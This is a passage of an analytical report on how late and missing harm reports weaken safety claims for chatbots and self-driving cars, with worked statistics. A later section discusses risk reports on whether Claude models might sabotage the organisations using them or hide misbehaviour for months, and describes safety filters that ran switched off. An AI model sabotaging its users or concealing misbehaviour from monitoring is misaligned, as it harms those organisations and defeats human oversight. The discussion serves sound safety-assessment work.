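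NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's reporting on 19 August 2025. The opening document, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), lists 123 reports that Tesla filed "several months or more" after the crashes. Most had been due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla filed many of them in a single batch of unstated size and the others on a rolling basis.

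Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA gave more detail in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter it sent to Tesla in September and revised in October. Preliminary information suggested that faulty communication modules in some cars had affected the data Tesla received. In the revised letter, NHTSA added that Tesla had recognised that some data sources were failing to identify reportable crashes as intended, and had begun reviewing older data.

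The explanation matters because this deadline also ran from notice, so a report filed months late could still be on time if Tesla had only just learned of the crash. Tesla had listed its source for some of the crashes as an "Internal Data Process Review", and NHTSA asked when the first Tesla employee heard about each of them. A carmaker may hold the data on a crash for months before any employee looks at it, just as OpenAI held the record of the Medicare intrusion. If holding the data counts as "notice", the carmaker could be breaking the rules by not reporting the crash during those months.

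Some crashes may be missing from the record. NHTSA asked Tesla about allegations that it knew of crashes through consumer claims and had not reported them. The agency also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which NHTSA had learned of from an article in The Independent. Neither question is a finding against Tesla.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers crashes in glare, dust and similar conditions while Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which requires driver supervision, was on. One fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it 212 days later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began to develop an update to the system that detects when the cameras can't see properly. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents that NHTSA had identified. The timing alone doesn't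 prove that the report prompted the update, or that Tesla could have started sooner. NHTSA also concluded that limitations in how Tesla labelled its internal data could have led to under-reporting of similar crashes.

The audit appears to be unresolved. Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November 2025, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret permanently, including Tesla's process for identifying and investigating incidents. Answers in the audit were due on 16 January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), which concerns another Tesla investigation. There has been no public sign of a finding or a fine since then.

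The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the maximum daily rate, the fine reaches that ceiling after roughly 5,000 days of lateness, added across all reports in the series. If NHTSA treated all 123 reports as one series, this would happen once each report was 41 days late, and further delay would not increase Tesla's fine.

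### What a batch does to a monthly trend

Tesla's 2,308 reports work out at about 46 a month. Suppose that 46 reportable crashes really happen every month, but that a data fault hides five of them each month for a year. In month 13 the company repairs the fault and files the 60 missing reports together. (These numbers are invented, apart from the average of 46.)

| | Each of months 1 to 12 | Month 13 | Month 14 |
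|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes that happened | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Reports filed during the month | 41 | 106 | 46 |

When crashes are plotted by filing date, they seem to jump by almost 160% in month 13 and then fall by 57%. A company that released new software in month 14 could appear to have cut its crashes by more than half.

Plotting the crashes by the date they happened removes the jump, because the 60 late reports are then counted in the correct months. But for the year before the batch arrives, the record would still show 41 crashes a month instead of 46, and the 11% drop at the start of the fault would look like a small improvement in safety. The regulator would have no reason to suspect missing reports, because the ones it did receive came on time.

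The usual corrections for delay also give wrong estimates after a batch. At the end of month 13, a chain ladder would contain twelve earlier months, each of which had gained five reports at a different age, from one to twelve months after the crashes. The method would treat the batch as growth at each of those ages and project the same growth for month 13. The growth factors multiply to about 1.44, so it would estimate that month 13 will eventually have 66 crashes, although the true total is the 46 already on record.

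An analyst who knew that all 60 reports came from one repaired fault could leave them out when estimating future delays and still count the crashes. Outside analysts can know this only if the company or the regulator publishes what went wrong, when the fault began and which reports it affected. Some of the material that Tesla asked NHTSA to keep secret may be what they need.

### What a reporting duty can add

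Even an imperfect reporting requirement can reveal far more cases than the press does. California's mandatory collision reports listed 793 crashes, more than ten times the number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. Such a requirement can also reveal harm to people who have no lawyer and whose injuries would not interest a journalist.

Standard dates would be almost as useful as the extra cases, because they would separate the delay before the company knew of a harm from the delay afterwards. In the device data, nearly one report in six had a missing or invalid date, so including a space for it on the form is not enough. The FDA could reject such reports until the manufacturer corrected them, though that might delay urgent warnings.

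Companies know how much people use their products, so they could also supply the exposure figures that court dockets and news databases lack. NHTSA's crash order does not require this. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that carmakers need not report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, and urged NHTSA to require both. Without mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports. The agency has described the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, not a tool for comparing companies. That purpose is reasonable, since a single report of a steering failure can justify an investigation whatever the mileage.

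The exposure figures would have to match the definition of harm. According to the senators, Tesla's safety statistics count a crash as involving Full Self-Driving only if the software was on within five seconds before impact, while the federal order uses 30 seconds. If a driver took control ten seconds before a collision, the crash would appear in the federal record but not in Tesla's rate. Definitions can also change. Claims Journal notes that NHTSA loosened some of its reporting requirements in 2025, which could lower the number of reports even if the number of crashes stayed the same.

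The senators also pointed out that automatic reporting can miss some of the worst crashes, because a car whose communication system is destroyed may send no data. A chatbot provider has a similar problem when a user dies, because the log stops. In both cases, the company may not learn of the harm unless someone else reports it.

Wei and Heim recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people. They cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the aviation authority's reporting systems. Employees of the authority's air traffic organisation supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources. The United States reached the estimated 91% without requiring pilots to report wildlife strikes. But these strikes are easier to detect and attribute than most harms from chatbots,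 because a pilot usually notices a bird hitting the aircraft and the bird leaves physical evidence.

Overlapping sources can also be used to estimate the fraction of injuries that are reported, which correcting for delay cannot do. Suppose a company files 40 injuries in a year and hospitals independently file 30, with 20 on both lists. The company has found 20 of the hospitals' 30 cases, or two-thirds. If it found the same share of all injuries, its 40 cases are two-thirds of a total of about 60. The estimated total is too low if cases that are easy for the company to find also tend to be easy for hospitals to find. This is likely with chatbots, because a company and a doctor may both learn of a case only when a relative discovers the chat log.

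Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, since the prospect of a fine can deter people from volunteering information. They suggest running a separate system for each purpose. For a count of harms, that would mean accepting confidential reports from engineers and clinicians alongside the company's compulsory ones, and checking whether they describe the same events. An editorial published with the device study argued that reports of any kind should supplement active surveillance, in which researchers search data from routine health care for injuries instead of waiting for manufacturers to report them.

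## How long before a claim of safety can be supported

Companies and regulators often have to judge a product before anyone has blamed it for an injury in a lawsuit, news story or compulsory report. Abraham and colleagues call this stage "no evidenced occurrence" and warn that a lack of evidence of harm differs from evidence that no harm has occurred. An empty record still provides some information, and an analyst can calculate how much.

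### The rule of three

If harms occur independently at a constant rate r and the record contains all of them, the chance of seeing no reports over an exposure E is e^(−rE). This chance falls to 5% when rE is about 3. A true rate above 3/E would therefore produce at least one report more than 95% of the time, so if no reports have appeared, 3/E is a 95% upper limit on the rate.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. After 300 operations without that complication, a surgeon can rule out a risk above 1%, but has no grounds for claiming that the risk is as low as one in a thousand.

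The surgeon sees most complications within days. For harms that people report late or never, the analyst has to replace exposure with effective exposure:

effective exposure = exposure × reporting fraction × average share of eventual reports already received

upper limit on the harm rate = 3 ÷ effective exposure

Suppose a new chatbot has one million user-months in each of its first three months and no reported harm. If every harm were reported immediately, dividing 3 by three million would give a limit of 1 harm per million user-months. If delays are exponential with a mean of five months, as in the earlier examples, only 25% of the eventual reports have arrived, so effective exposure is 0.74 million user-months and the limit is 4 per million. If, in addition, people only ever report 10% of harms, the limit is 40 per million.

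These limits are the highest rates at which an empty record would not be surprising. They are not estimates of the actual rate, which could be zero. A single report would raise them considerably, changing the 3 in the formula to 4.7 and the limit of 4 per million to 6.4.

Some statisticians object to relying on such limits. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* compares the rule of three with Bayesian methods, which start from a prior, an assumption about which rates are plausible, and update it with the data. Different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting answers. In the chatbot example, treating every rate as equally likely beforehand gives the same limit of 4 per million, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 2.6. The paper recommends using what is already known about the rate and being candid about the remaining uncertainty, instead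 of picking a deliberately cautious number. That is sound advice for a surgeon with decades of data on similar operations, but the developer and the regulator of a new chatbot may disagree about which prior to use.

### What waiting can and cannot fix

Latency of assurance is the time from a period of use to the date when evidence can support a stated limit on that period's harm rate. Rearranging the formula shows what share of the eventual reports must have arrived, with none of them blaming the product:

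share needed = 3 ÷ (claimed limit × exposure × reporting fraction)

If the answer is more than 1, waiting longer will never support the claim. The table covers the chatbot's first three months of use, as the record becomes more complete, and assumes that no report ever arrives.

| Months since launch | Share of eventual reports received | Limit per million if all harms are eventually reported | Limit per million if 10% are |
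|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 4.0 | 40 |
| 6 | 59% | 1.7 | 17 |
| 12 | 88% | 1.1 | 11 |
| 24 | 99% | 1.0 | 10 |

If every harm were reported, the developer could claim a rate below 2 per million about five months after launch. If only 10% were reported, the developer would need five times more reports than will ever exist to make the same claim. Waiting two years removes almost all of the error from delay but doesn't reduce the error from harms that nobody reports.

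For a finished period of use, 95% of eventual reports arrive within about 15 months of onset. If use continues at a steady pace, new harms keep occurring, so the average share of eventual reports received for the whole period since launch reaches 80% only after about 25 months and 95% after about 100 months.

The limit can still keep falling as continued use adds to total exposure. Under steady use and full reporting, effective exposure eventually trails total exposure by the mean delay, or five months of use. At one million user-months a month, a claim of under 1 per million would then take 6.7 months to support instead of three. With 10% reporting, it would take about 35 months. Both figures assume a constant harm rate, which is hard to defend if the developer changes the model during that time.

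### Short medians and long tails

The five-month exponential is only an illustration. The next table repeats the calculation with the sixteen delays from death to lawsuit, and with the log-normal curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to reports about self-driving cars. The table excludes harms that are never recorded.

| Delay pattern | Median delay | Limit per million after the first three months | Received a year after onset | Time to receive 95% |
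|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, five-month mean | 3.5 months | 4.0 | 91% | 15 months |
| Lawsuits over chatbot deaths | 5 months | About 34 | 88% | 22 months |
| Self-driving reports | 17 days | 1.7 | 88% | 40 months |

The median delay is nine times as long for lawsuits as for self-driving reports, yet a year after onset the two records are equally complete. A reader who knew only the medians would expect the self-driving record to fill faster after that, but it fills more slowly because its delays have a much longer tail.

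How long a developer must wait before it can support a claim of safety depends on how much more use the product has had than the claim requires. If the product has had twice the required use, half of the reports are enough, so the wait is the median delay, which is 17 days for self-driving reports. If it has had only 5% more use than required, the developer needs 95% of the reports, and the wait for self-driving reports grows to more than three years. A developer can therefore support a loose claim about a widely used product early, but has to wait for the slowest reports to support a claim close to the limit of what the product's use allows.

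The lawsuit figures are uncertain for both short and long delays. Only three of the sixteen delays were under three months, so little of the first quarter's harm would have led to a suit by the end of that quarter. The 22-month figure comes from a single case, the Peralta suit. The earlier correction for missing cases suggested, on almost no data, that half of all suits take more than 13 months. If so, about 47% of suits would be filed within a year instead of 88%, and the limit on a year-old period of use would nearly double.

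### Models that leave before the reports arrive

Fifteen months is longer than most recent models stay in service. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists when the company stops serving each Claude model, and many models' full names contain a date close to their release. From that date, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lasted 13, and Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14. Haiku 3, from 2024, lasted 25. If a model were used steadily for 13 months and reporting delays averaged five months, 36% of the eventual reports would still be to come on the day it was retired. With the lawsuit delays, half would still be to come.

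Developers replace their leading models much sooner than they retire them. Anthropic appears to set each model's earliest retirement date a year after its release. Judging by those dates, it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and four successors by 22 September, one every 57 days on average. If customers always moved to the newest version, about 17% of the eventual reports about each version would have arrived by the time the next one came out.

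How long a model stays in service also depends on where people use it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after 21 months. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), business customers could still use it in custom chatbots until 3 April, and software developers could use it after that. OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March, about four months after their release. GitHub (2026) scheduled Opus 4.6 to be removed from every feature of its Copilot coding assistant on 1 September, although Anthropic intends to serve the model until at least February 2027.

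When OpenAI replaced models, it moved existing chats to newer ones, so someone who confided in ChatGPT for a year may have talked to several models in one thread. If that person comes to harm, the analyst has to decide which model to count the case under.

Insurers face the same problem. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note that claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices and standards, and many of its lessons about AI will be out of date by then. They estimate that the cycle of development, deployment and learning from use takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with ten years for cars. A carmaker that waits 15 months for complete data can therefore still apply it to the same model of car, while an AI developer will usually be applying it to a successor.

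### Counting an old model's record for a new one

Engineers who assess self-driving cars have worked on this problem for years, since every software update raises the question of whether earlier miles still count. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) complains that existing practice tends to reuse all the old evidence or throw all of it away. Its authors, at the University of Warwick, propose counting a weighted amount instead. In the terms used here, a simple version would be

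effective exposure = new model's effective exposure + w × old model's effective exposure

where w is between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.2, an old model's ten million effective user-months without a reported harm would count as two million for its successor. After one million of its own, the successor could claim a rate below 1 per million.

It is difficult to justify how much weight version A's record should carry in a safety claim about version B. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) starts from the probability that B is no worse than A. If this is certain, every mile that A has driven without a fatality counts for B. At 99%, enough miles by A can support the claim for B without any testing of B. At 80%, B still needed extensive testing of its own even after A had driven 69 million miles without a fatality.

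A simplified calculation shows why being 80% confident that B is no worse than A helps so little. Suppose that B is practically harmless if it is no worse than A, and otherwise causes harm at a rate of exactly 1 per million user-months. Reducing the 20% chance of the bad case to 5% would take about 1.6 million effective user-months of B without a report. That is still about half of what the rule of three would require without A. The published method is stricter because it uses the prior beliefs that give the claim the least support while remaining consistent with the stated assumptions.

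*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes a stricter position, that using data from earlier versions of machine-learning software is probably infeasible because nobody can explain the models well enough to show what an update has left unchanged. This seems too strict to apply to every kind of harm. A developer that retrains a chatbot to write better code may have little reason to expect worse advice about epilepsy drugs, and can test whether the advice has changed. But if the retraining was meant to make the chatbot warmer, the earlier version's record on emotional dependence is a poor guide to how the new version will affect users.

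Evidence about one chatbot is safest to apply to its successor when the developer can show that the relevant behaviour has not worsened, when similar people use the new model for similar things, and when harms from the old model have had time to be reported. The engineers can mostly take the last condition for granted, because a fatal crash is known about immediately. For chatbots, it conflicts with the other two, because older models have fuller records but are less similar to the new one. If each new version halves the weight of the earlier evidence, the record of Opus 4.6 would count for about 6% of its original weight by Opus 5.5, four versions later.

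Developers can also release a model in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer limits a vehicle's early deployment and expands it as safe operation accumulates. A chatbot developer that doubled its user base every month on this principle would have little evidence to support each expansion. With a mean delay of five months between harm and report, the developer would at any point have received only about 22% of the eventual reports of harms that had already occurred.

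### Developers' arguments from uneventful deployment

AI companies already use uneventful deployment as evidence of safety, though mainly about a different danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations that use it. It argues, in part, that people had used earlier models, including Opus 4.5, so widely and for such important work that warning signs would probably have appeared if those models had been pursuing harmful goals. The company reasoned that Opus 4.6 was similar enough for this evidence to apply to it too.

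METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and said it was more confident because the model had been in public use "for weeks" without a major incident. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) made the same argument about Claude Mythos Preview, but gave it less weight because the new model was much more capable than Opus 4.6.

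Anthropic does not state in either document how long it had observed the predecessor, but the release dates set a maximum. The last column shows how complete the record would be under steady use if reports took five months on average to appear. The five months is illustrative, since nobody has measured the delay for sabotage.

| Document | Most recent model cited as uneventful | Longest possible observation | Share of eventual reports received |
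|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Opus 4.5 | About 3 months | 25% |
| METR, March 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 5 weeks | 11% |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 2 months | 18% |

A short window matters more for some behaviours than for others. Anthropic's main concern was a model that consistently pursued a harmful goal across many kinds of conversation. Such a model might misbehave thousands of times a week, and some of that would probably surface quickly. A few uneventful weeks are much weaker evidence against behaviour that appears only in rare situations, and Anthropic concedes that its case is somewhat weaker there. Anthropic also acknowledges in both documents that a model might misbehave only in ways that would go unnoticed for many months after release. It considered this very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6, largely because it would expect to see less carefully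 hidden misbehaviour first.

Anthropic accepts the argument only if the predecessor is similar in training and not dramatically less capable, and if the company had a good view of how people used it. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) left out most evidence from the deployment of Opus 4 so that the analysis could apply to later models. The company found that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

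A period without recorded incidents also supports a claim of safety only if someone would have noticed an incident. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access, and that the setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flagged messages. The company's routine monitoring therefore had effectively no chance of recording a dangerous request in those 133 million exchanges, so the lack of recorded incidents, however long it lasted, added no evidence of safety.

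Anthropic later had a model read every message people had sent during the eleven-month gap. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, most of which came from the company's own staff or from authorised attempts to find weaknesses. Employees read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search provided evidence about that period after the fact, at least about what people had asked for. But the February report had overlooked these platforms, and Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed at that time as low instead of very low.

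In the same August report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from very low to low, for a different reason. Other incidents had emerged from models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic wanted the rating to reflect its increased uncertainty, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Weeks earlier, it had rated Opus 5 very low, partly because the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which had the same rating. By September, Anthropic was using the higher rating in its assessment of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. If one model's rating depends on another's, a late discovery about the earlier model weakens the support for both ratings.

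### Checking precursors against outcomes

A developer can count precursor signals within days, so signals that reliably predicted harm would remove most of the wait. Testing whether they predict harm by following flagged and unflagged users takes as long as waiting for the harms, but researchers might need to do it only once. If flagged users suffered ten times as many injuries as others, a developer could watch the signal in its next model instead of waiting another 15 months.

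Reducing a signal that predicts harm does not always reduce the harm. Irregular heartbeats are a warning sign after a heart attack, and doctors prescribed the drugs encainide and flecainide to suppress them, believing this would save lives. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

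Talk of suicide with a chatbot probably predicts suicide, because despair causes both. If a developer trained its model to close these conversations quickly, such talk would decline, but some users might stop mentioning their plans or confide in another product. Users flagged for talking about suicide would still be at higher risk than other users, so checking the correlation would not reveal the problem. Researchers would have to compare several versions of the model and see whether those that reduced talk of suicide also reduced the number of injuries.

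Signals based on the chatbot's own replies are less vulnerable to this, since a reply that encourages self-harm is bad whatever the user does next. OpenAI estimated that a new model gave 65% fewer unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm. This is useful evidence of improvement, but it does not measure the effect on deaths.

### Asking users and searching health records

A company could survey a random sample of a given week's users six months later, without waiting for victims to find a lawyer or a journalist. It could ask about hospital visits, lost jobs and lost money, and whether a chatbot had played any part. Users who had died could not reply, and those in the worst condition might not want to, so researchers would have to trace both groups through relatives or official records.

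Surveys are too small to rule out very rare harms directly. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of under one in a million would take three million replies without a case. Surveys are more useful for estimating the reporting fraction. Suppose a survey of 100,000 people found 20 serious harms, two of which were already in a public database. The estimated reporting fraction would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 32%. In the example of the new chatbot, that interval would put the limit anywhere from about 13 to over 300 per million. This range is very wide, but it would be based on some data, whereas the 10% used until now was invented.

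Health records could reveal deaths and injuries that nobody has linked to a chatbot. Active surveillance of medicines already uses records in this way. Researchers define an outcome, such as liver failure, and repeatedly compare how often it occurs in people who took a drug and in similar people who did not.

Prescription records show who was exposed to a drug. Hospitals have no equivalent record of chatbot use, and chatbot providers, which do have one, don't know which users end up in hospital. Linking the two sets of records would require users' consent or a law that permits it, along with strict protection for extremely private data. A cheaper first step would be the complete count suggested earlier, in which one hospital asks every patient with a given injury about chatbot use.

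Even with linked records, researchers would struggle to detect a small increase in a common harm. In the earlier invented example, 30 in every 100,000 users flagged for suicidal planning came to serious harm, and 28 would have done so without the chatbot. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 11 million flagged users and 11 million comparable people who did not use a chatbot. ChatGPT has about 1.2 million flagged users in a week.

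A large effect would be far easier to find. If chatbot use doubled the risk from 28 to 56 in 100,000, about 84,000 people in each group would be enough to detect it. A regulator using linked records could therefore learn fairly soon whether a chatbot was a major cause of serious harm among vulnerable users, but might never learn whether it was a minor one.

Insurance could also provide data on harms to businesses. A company whose AI agent deletes a customer's files has a financial reason to tell its insurer. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers pool incident data and encourage or require a technical investigation before settling a major claim. Claims arrive too slowly to rely on alone, so they also want insurers to base prices partly on repeated stress tests of each system. Those tests would be quick, but like other precursors, they would need checking against later losses.

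### What a trial could detect

Randomised trials address both delay and under-reporting, because researchers contact every participant on a schedule. They also make it easier to establish cause, since chance decides who gets which product.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the larger trials of this kind. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice modes, and to different kinds of conversation, and measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

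The trial amounted to about 900 user-months. An injury that struck one participant in 327 over the four weeks, or about 3,300 per million user-months, would have had a 95% chance of appearing at least once. A rarer injury could easily have been absent, so the trial was thousands of times too small to test a claim of one in a million. Even if a case had appeared, it would not have shown that ChatGPT was the cause, because every group used ChatGPT, leaving no comparison group. A four-week trial would also miss a dependency that took six months to develop.

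The trial was a reasonable size for its purpose, which was to measure changes that many people experience to some degree. Testing for a harm that affects one user in a million each month would require at least three million people for a month, with follow-up long enough for the harm to appear.

Only a developer could run a trial that large, by randomly choosing which users receive a new model first. Companies routinely compare versions of a product this way, but they usually measure clicks and subscriptions. They could also measure injuries by adding surveys or, with users' consent, linking to health records. Giving vulnerable users a model that the developer believed was more dangerous would be unethical, so the most defensible trial would compare two safeguards when nobody yet knows which works better.
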